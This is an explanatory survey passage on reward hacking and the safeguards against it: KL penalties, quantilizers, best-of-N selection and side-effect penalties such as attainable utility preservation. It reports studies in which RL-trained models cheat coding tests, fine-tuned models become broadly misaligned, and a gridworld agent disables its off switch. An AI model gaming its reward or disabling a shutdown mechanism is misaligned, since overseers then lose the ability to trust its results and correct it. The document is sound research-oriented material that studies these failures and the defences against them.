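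Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out when training on rule-based rewards. Lambert reports that the developers of the later GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi models differ. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability, while Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

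Lambert also describes TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. His team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

The argument from reliable checks is strongest for math, where a correct final answer is hard to fake. Agents that write software have more ways to cheat, as the Cursor audit showed, and several of the recipes without a penalty are for such agents. The developers of those recipes have removed a safeguard against reward hacking where the proxy is weaker than in math. It is less clear how much protection they lost, because the small penalties in Golechha and colleagues' runs mostly failed to stop the cheating.

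The newer agent recipes that dropped the KL penalty toward the starting model still limit how far each update can move from the current policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) distinguishes the purposes of these two constraints. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, while the limit on updates keeps training stable. The paper combines both in a single objective.

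The stability problem comes from the way developers train large agents. One copy of the model, the sampler, generates the episodes while another copy learns from them. An episode can last for dozens of turns, and by the time it ends, the learning copy may have changed. The two copies also run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training corrects for these differences using the ratio of the two probabilities, which can become extremely large for rare tokens. In TMax, runs became less stable when episodes had more than ten turns, but not when they had fewer than five.

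Newer methods leave the affected tokens out of the update. DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates how much the sampler and the learning copy differ at each token and ignores the token if the gap is too large. Lambert says that GLM-5's IcePop and the limit on the log-ratio in Kimi's recipe serve the same purpose.

These methods limit how far the model can move in one step, but not how far it can move in total. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each update moves the policy by only 0.0001 nats, or 0.01 in d, the square root of the divergence. If a thousand updates all push in the same direction, d reaches 10 and the divergence reaches 100 nats. The model could drift into a reward hack even if every update were stable.

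### What a model forgets

A model can also lose old abilities while it learns a new task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, yet the models improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the models reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities.

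The link Lambert describes between forward KL and forgetting comes from this work. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on the new task, so developers can estimate forgetting without testing every old ability. They took a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothes, trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how well it still recognized clothes. The divergence predicted forgetting very closely in this network, with an R² of 0.96, and less closely in language models, with an R² of 0.71. Changes to the model's weights were much worse predictors even in the small network, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

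The digit task accepted any even digit as a label for an even number, so many solutions got a perfect score. The researchers could calculate which of these was closest to the original network. When they used that solution to generate examples for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the network moves from the original, and that reinforcement learning causes less of it because it tends to move the network a short distance.

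Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own outputs. Training can only reinforce answers the model already produces, whereas example answers from elsewhere may pull it toward a very different way of writing. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under certain mathematical conditions, training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always pass. If the set of possible policies is broad enough, this is the starting policy conditioned on success, and its divergence is −log p, where p is the starting policy's success rate. For a model that solves 30% of its problems, that divergence is only 1.2 nats.

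Staying close to the starting policy in KL divergence does not prevent reward hacking. If a tenth of the starting policy's passing programs cheat the tests, then a tenth of the programs written by the closest policy that always passes will also cheat.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty reduces forgetting. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the penalty's coefficient β set to 0.05 and to zero. The two settings led to similar gains on the new task and similar losses on old ones, except when Llama models learned to follow precise instructions. The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning was far larger. When the 8B Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers lowered its average score on other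 tasks by 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning did not lower it.

The other tasks included two safety datasets, so forgetting could also mean a loss of safety training. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did much less damage if the model generated its own fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. They agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy data helps, but the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

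### Penalizing divergence to prevent emergent misalignment

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then started giving harmful answers to everyday questions, including suggestions of self-harm. Broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. It is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since the training data may look fairly harmless.

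Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested the KL penalty as one of several defenses in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it general questions. After training on the bad legal advice, 25.3% of its answers were misaligned without the penalty and 2.2% with it. The penalty reduced misalignment by more than 90% on all four datasets and made incoherent answers much rarer.

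The researchers applied the penalty only to the fine-tuning data, yet it prevented misbehavior on unrelated questions. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that divergence on the new task predicts changes on other tasks.

The model also learned less from the training data. The share of bad answers within the legal domain fell from 22.7% to 8.7%, but the penalty can block harmless learning just as well. Kaczér and colleagues created an algebra task in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the penalty, the model scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

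The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty, compared with 41.6% without it. The model could do neither the Faroese task nor the algebra task at first, so a low starting score can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps the algebra task was harder because the original model was confident in a conflicting answer, whereas on the Faroese questions it mostly lacked knowledge.

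Another defense did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in a small number of safe examples, chosen because a misaligned model would assign them much lower probability than an aligned one. With 5% of such data, misalignment fell by 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols. The penalty's protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty.

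There is less evidence about emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. In Golechha and colleagues' first set of runs, models that learned to cheat only sometimes became broadly misaligned. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 4.0% on their combined measure of misalignment without a KL penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of β = 0.02. In later experiments, Golechha, Black and Bloom found less misalignment with the penalty, but the models still cheated, and their written reasoning matched their behavior less closely.

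## How quantilizers work and what they guarantee

A quantilizer limits divergence for each action separately, whereas a KL penalty limits the average. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a precise form of satisficing, which means accepting an action that is good enough instead of seeking the best one.

A well-known weakness of satisficers is that they have no reason to avoid building another system that maximizes, which is one good way to get an acceptable result. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will rarely do this as long as building a maximizer is very unlikely under its reference distribution.

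### Sampling from the top fraction

Let D(a) be the probability that the reference takes action a, and let q be a number between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and adds up their reference probabilities from the top until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the quantilizer counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It then samples from this top portion in proportion to the counted probabilities, so each action in it has probability D(a)/q, except a partly counted last action, which has less. At q = 1, the quantilizer behaves exactly like the reference. As q approaches zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the reference can produce.

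The earlier example of three replies, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5, shows the effect of q. Suppose the proxy is right about the short and detailed answers, but the hack, which is confident nonsense, has a true reward of −5.

| q | Short answer | Detailed answer | Hack | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
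| 0.3 | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | −5.00 |

The true reward rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At the best setting, nearly all replies are detailed answers, whereas no KL penalty could raise their share above about 37%. The quantilizer does better here because it uses only the ranking of replies. If the reward model gave the nonsense 5,000 points instead of 5, the shares in the table would stay the same. However, the example favors the quantilizer, since good answers make up most of the top third.

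### The guarantee and why no rule improves on it

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The guarantee takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The first line holds because the quantilizer assigns probability D(a)/q to each action above the cutoff, at most that to the action at the cutoff, and zero to every action below it. The second line means that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost under the reference distribution.

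To apply this to a disaster, let c be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. If the reference causes it one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most one time in 100,000. This bound holds no matter which actions are harmful or how badly the proxy misjudges them.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward possible for a given limit on worst-case expected hidden cost. Suppose the designers know only that the reference's average hidden cost is at most k. For any decision rule, let t be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability. The whole average cost of k could come from that one action, in which case the rule's expected cost would be t · k. It can't be higher, by the same argument as before, so the worst case depends only on t. To get the most proxy reward for a given t, a rule should multiply the probability of the action with the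 highest proxy reward by t, then do the same for the next highest, and continue until the probabilities add up to one. That rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

In the three-reply example, the KL penalty at β = 1 makes the hack about fifty times as likely and gives an average proxy reward of 2.76. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 has the same worst-case harm but gives a higher average of 3.00.

If a rule takes actions the reference never takes, its worst-case loss has no limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this problem affects many methods that mix imitation with optimization. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the reference gives any exact action a probability of zero. A method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations could therefore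 incur an arbitrarily large loss.

Since the guarantee is relative to the reference, it offers little protection if the reference is bad. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers among other decision rules, but with a uniform reference. Such a quantilizer isn't actually mild, because a uniform reference makes a strange outcome as likely as an ordinary one.

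### When imitation or optimization has the better guarantee

The proof requires the hidden part of the true reward to be a cost. Carey examined what happens when it can also be a benefit. In his framework, the true reward is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which it does not. The agent also has demonstrations, and the average implicit reward of the demonstrated behavior is at least −k, because a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions is assumed to show it in the demonstrations.

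If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed some number c, a quantilizer still has a guarantee:

E_Q[true reward] ≥ E_Q[proxy reward] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

Setting c = 0 gives Taylor's original result. A positive c weakens the guarantee quickly. At q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine units, because the reference's performance may depend on benefits that the quantilizer discards.

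Suppose a warehouse manager skips an inspection in 1% of decisions, losing $1,000 on average each time, and makes an extra check in another 1%, saving $1,000 on average each time. These hidden effects cancel out. If the proxy reward measures speed, skipped inspections rank highest and extra checks rank lowest. A 0.1-quantilizer then skips inspections in 10% of decisions and never makes an extra check, so it loses an average of $100 per decision. If the loss and the saving were each $1 million, the quantilizer would lose an average of $100,000 per decision, while the manager would still break even.

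When implicit reward has no limit in either direction, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. When harm is limited but benefit is not, every intermediate quantilizer has a worse guarantee than either plain imitation or plain optimization. Limited harm caps what an optimizer can lose, so it may as well take the highest-scoring action. Quantilization has the best guarantee only where unmeasured effects are mostly harmful and can be very harmful. That describes some narrow tasks reasonably well, but it fits poorly when a system's work can have large unmeasured benefits.

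### Tests against imitation

Carey also built three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. In the first, a car has to get out of a valley as fast as possible, but the proxy reward is how far right it is at each moment. An agent trained on this proxy stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In the second, a hopping robot should travel far and stay up, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward, so the optimized robot leaned forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and scored points. The true reward subtracted a penalty for this.

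The demonstrations were 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To make a quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy reward. The ordinary imitator learned from all of them.

The quantilizers got more true reward than the optimizers on all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on the robot task, with a q of 0.01. Quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on imitation there, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward could only be negative in that task, but the results there showed no clear trend with q.

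These results are stronger evidence about the training method than about the theorem, because a network trained on a few recordings only approximates the top fraction of a distribution, and the top tenth of the pinball recordings is just 38 games. They do show that filtering demonstrations by a faulty reward can be worse than not filtering them.

### How mild steps compound

The guarantee covers a single choice. An agent that quantilizes at every step can make a sequence of n actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

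Suppose a trader makes an aggressive purchase one day in ten, and the proxy reward ranks these purchases highest. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately each day will make an aggressive purchase every day. Each purchase is ordinary for the trader, but twenty in a row are 10²⁰ times as likely as they would be under the trader.

If each purchase does its own separate harm, the guarantee still holds, because the expected harm is at most ten times higher on each day and therefore in total. The guarantee fails when the harm comes from the purchases combined. Twenty purchases in the same direction might crash a market that could absorb any one of them. MIRI reports that Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

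One remedy is to quantilize whole plans. The agent ranks complete sequences of trades the trader might make and picks from the top tenth, which restores the limit of ten for anything that happens during the plan. This is safer but raises profit much less. Suppose daily profits are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000. Choosing from the top tenth each day raises the expected profit by about $175,000 over 100 days. The total profit of a 100-day plan has a standard deviation of only $10,000, so choosing from the top tenth of plans raises the expected profit by about $17,500.

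Another remedy models step-by-step choice as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has an unknown, nonnegative cost per visit, and the designers know only that the reference's average cost per visit is at most η.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, and Z_ref(s) the share for the reference. These shares are the policies' occupancy measures. As before, the worst case puts the whole hidden cost on the state whose share has risen by the largest factor. The policy with the best guarantee, called the quantilal policy, therefore maximizes

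E_Zπ[R(s)] − η · exp(D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_ref)),

where R(s) is the proxy reward in state s and D∞ is the logarithm of the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s). If the policy visits some states three times as often as the reference and none more than that, it pays 3η. If it visits a state that the reference never reaches, it pays an infinite amount.

This version can catch the trader's twenty purchases if the state includes the size of the trader's position. The real trader almost never holds a position that large, so the ratio for that state is enormous. Unlike the KL penalty, this penalty also depends on which states the actions lead to.

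No simple top-fraction rule works here, because the agent can choose only its actions and can't freely set its share of time in each state. But when the process is finite and fully known, linear programming can find the quantilal policy in polynomial time. If future rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, the policy can choose actions based on the current state alone. It may need to choose at random, though, which an ordinary reward maximizer never has to do.

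Language model agents are a much harder case. Their state is usually the whole text of the interaction so far, and hardly any two interactions are the same. Developers could not estimate the largest ratio across all such states from samples, because the reference would never have visited most of them.

### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

A developer can easily approximate a quantilizer for a single reply by drawing 100 replies from the reference and picking one at random from the ten with the highest proxy reward. The limit still holds exactly, so no reply becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference. A reply with probability D(y) appears 100 · D(y) times on average, and the developer picks each copy with a probability of at most one in ten, so the reply's final probability is at most 10 · D(y).

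The more common method is best-of-N, which always keeps the top draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution when no two replies have the same score. If F(y) is the probability that a reply from the reference scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-N returns y with probability

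F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

Best-of-N returns a reply y with probability at most N · D(y), because it can return y only if y appears among the N draws. It therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but it gets less proxy reward, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies. For example, the best of ten draws lies on average at the 91st percentile of the reference model's replies, while a random choice from the top tenth lies on average at the 95th.

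In the three-reply example, best-of-10 returns the detailed answer 87.6% of the time, the hack 9.6% and the short answer 2.8%, which is close to the 0.1-quantilizer's rates.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

or 1.4 nats for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Many papers, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit and gave a simple counterexample. If a model has just two equally likely replies, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when every reply is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice in N draws, as is usual with long texts.

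*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar limits for a family of divergences that put increasing weight on the largest probability ratios. The extreme case is D∞, the measure in the quantilal policy's objective. Its limit is log N, which agrees with the simple argument that no reply becomes more than N times as likely.

### Reward hacking in best-of-N and its remedies

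Best-of-N needs no training, so developers can strengthen the optimization just by drawing more replies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that doing so eventually makes the results worse. They measure a reward model's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error on the reference model's replies. A large error on a very rare reply hardly affects ε, but it matters a great deal once N is large enough for that reply to be drawn and selected.

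They also found a limit that applies to every selection method. Take a better policy that the developers would like to match, and let C be the average factor by which its replies are more likely than under the reference. For any method, there are cases that fit these numbers in which its true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall depends on the reference through C, which is small if good replies are already common under the reference. In that case, a mediocre reward model is good enough.

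Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N replies and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. The accepted replies approximately follow a policy with a fixed penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL when rare replies become much more likely. On GSM8K math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy leveled off. With their method, drawing more replies only brings the output closer to the chosen policy. Similarly, for a quantilizer with q fixed at 0.1, drawing 10,000 replies instead of 100 gives a better estimate of the cutoff but doesn't make the selection stricter.

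Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who has overestimated the item most. They prove that as N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction or reverses once. The true reward can therefore rise and then fall, but it can also rise forever, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, even though they call reward hacking inevitable. The theorem rules out a curve with several peaks, so developers who find one peak don't need to look for another.

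Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks randomly among the N draws but favors high scores. In one test, they drew 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of them. With about 50 or more draws, the tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune's weakness is that it needs true scores. They suggest getting these once from a stronger model that is too expensive for regular use, but that model is also a proxy.

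In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that penalties on the whole distribution are too conservative because they discourage all unusual replies equally, including unusually good ones. Their method, caution, estimates how far to trust the reward model on each reply. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary replies. When the prediction is poor, the reply is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the method lowers the reply's score in proportion to the error.

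Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to N = 512 draws. They trained the small network only on GSM8K. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them non-mathematical. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
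| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking reply. This favors staying close to the reference, but it mostly shows how bad the reward model was on those problems.

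Part of the benefit may come from penalizing badly formatted replies. In one example, the model had to compare how much laundry two people did. It calculated one person's share from the wrong number, wrote a long explanation that reached a wrong answer, and left out the required answer line. The reward model still scored the reply above 99.8% of the others. Caution lowered its score, but Yu and colleagues think this was probably because of the missing line, so the method might not catch a wrong answer in the right format.

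These results are consistent with Taylor's optimality theorem, which applies when designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the reference. Caution adds the assumption that errors lie in unusual replies, and it can outperform a quantilizer when that assumption is right.

### The trade-off between safety and power

Lowering q makes a quantilizer optimize harder but weakens its guarantee. Halving q doubles the limit on expected harm and adds only one bit of selection, about as much as doubling the number of draws in best-of-N. If the designers want a plan so good that a person would think of it once in a billion tries, they need a q of about one in a billion, and the expected harm may then be as much as a billion times what the person would cause.

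Whether a good q exists depends on where the harmful actions lie in the ranking. If q is too large, most of the selected actions are mediocre, and if it is too small, most are harmful. Sometimes every high-scoring action is harmful, so no q helps and the designers need a better proxy, but they cannot tell from the ranking whether this is the case.

Designers could also discard the very top of the ranking, for example by having the quantilizer choose between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This would remove the hack in the three-reply example, but it helps only if the designers know that the worst actions are at the very top. Otherwise they give up reward, and the worst-case factor rises from 10 to about 11 because the same probability is spread over fewer actions.

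Another option is to choose among all actions whose proxy reward is within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions, but in the three-reply example only the hack would qualify. The rule is safer when ordinary plans can earn the maximum reward. For example, a robot that has to make exactly one paperclip, and has wire and pliers at hand, has many harmless ways to get the full score.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the trade-off makes quantilizers uncompetitive. Applying a quantilizer to a model that imitates people adds little optimization and greatly reduces safety, and developers could probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer. One reply is that a quantilizer should be compared with a system that searches for the highest score without any reference, since nobody expects it to be safer than its own reference. It is meant to be safer than such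 a system when the reference is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering.

The better the reference already is at a task, the less filtering is needed. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and an automatic check can recognize success, q = 0.3 is enough, and no attempt becomes more than 3.3 times as likely. The result is the same policy that Shenfeld and colleagues identified as the closest to the starting policy among those that always pass. A more capable reference therefore allows a larger q, which tightens the limit on added harm. But as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out, the actions of very capable agents are riskier to sample from, and some of those agents may be deceptive. The reference's own expected harm, which the limit multiplies, may therefore grow.

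## How side-effect penalties differ from a charge on behavior

Unlike a KL penalty or a quantilizer, a side-effect penalty depends on what an agent's actions do to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state with which the penalty compares the actual one, and the deviation measure puts a number on the difference. At each step, the agent receives

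r − λ · d(s; b),

where r is the task reward, s the current state, b the baseline state, d the deviation measure and λ the weight of the penalty.

An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A strict ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however much people wanted it.

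### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent also loses reward for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this problem interference. They tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated board of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so agents that used this baseline with either of two otherwise successful deviation measures took the dish off the belt.

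The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds no penalty. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good its task did. In a second gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent is penalized for every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is one point per step, an agent that leaves the vase in safety for 15 steps ends up with 35 points, while one that collects the reward and promptly puts the vase back on the belt keeps nearly all 50. With most versions of the penalty, the agents in the experiment learned to put the vase back.

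*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to keep an agent from undoing its own work to reduce its penalty. The baseline compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. An agent that rescues a vase is therefore penalized once, at the moment of the rescue, and gains nothing by reversing the rescue later.

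A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it lands, it breaks regardless of what the agent does at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A model of the environment simulates the future from the state after the agent's action and from the state after inaction, with the agent idle in both simulations, and the penalty is based on the difference between the two futures.

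### Measuring the deviation

One simple way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. In a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal, the agent cannot restore the starting state whichever way it pushes the box. Agents penalized with this measure took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved out.

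Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the discounted version it shrinks with the number of steps needed, and in the undiscounted version it is the chance of ever reaching x.

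If a robot can stand on any of ten squares, and a vase beside the shortest path to its goal is either intact or broken, there are 20 possible states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20, since it could break the vase later. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only ten. Breaking the vase loses half the states, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5λ. If each step costs one point and going around the vase takes two extra steps, the robot goes around when λ is above 4. If the task were instead to break an egg for 50 points, with the same loss of states, the robot would break the egg for any λ below 100.

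With several vases, the first one broken still adds 0.5 to the measure, but the second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125, because each break halves the number of reachable states. The tenth adds less than 0.001. The total therefore rises noticeably from one broken vase to two, but hardly at all from ten to a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would require some information about which states those are.

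Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could still collect, discounted over time, if it took action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

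The idea is that acts such as breaking equipment or spilling paint interfere with many different goals, probably including the one the designers failed to specify. In one gridworld, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because an agent that does so gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want.

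One of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds tests this with an off switch. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it can reach its goal, worth one point, only if it stays on. Suppose the sole auxiliary goal is to stay on, and each future step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250. Turner and colleagues calculate that comparing the disabling move with one idle step gives a difference of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on its next move. With λ = 0.67, the scaled penalty is about 0.003 points. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for reaching it is 0.67. That leaves a net reward of 0.33, so the agent disables the switch.

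With inaction rollouts, the agent stays on in one simulated future and shuts down in the other. The difference is then about 250 and the penalty is about 0.67. The penalty is more than the agent could gain, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

Turner and colleagues compared variants of the penalty in five gridworlds, each testing whether the agent avoided one behavior: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A variant passed a test if the agent avoided the behavior and, except in the off-switch test, completed its task.

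| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
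| AUP penalizing losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Most of the failures come from the baseline and from ignoring gains, and few depend on whether the penalty counts states or goals.

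### Side effects in a larger world

Each of these gridworlds has at most a few dozen states and one side effect to avoid. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. SafeLife has billions of states, and a pattern may fall apart long after an agent disturbs it.

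In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. They let the agent wander at random, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agents earned task reward for building or removing certain cells. A separate score, which the agents never saw, measured the damage to green cells elsewhere.

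AUP reduced this damage on all four tasks, compared with the same training algorithm without a penalty. On two building tasks, damage fell to 28% and 39% of the unpenalized level, and the agents earned more reward. On a third building task, which had more green cells in the way, damage fell to 63% and the agents earned less reward. On the removal task, damage fell by only a quarter and reward stayed about the same.

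A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state sometimes prevented more damage, but those agents earned less reward. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, they usually earned none. AUP puts little penalty on anything the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

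(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.97, the limit is 4.7 for an act that takes five steps to undo, compared with about 33 for one that nobody can undo.

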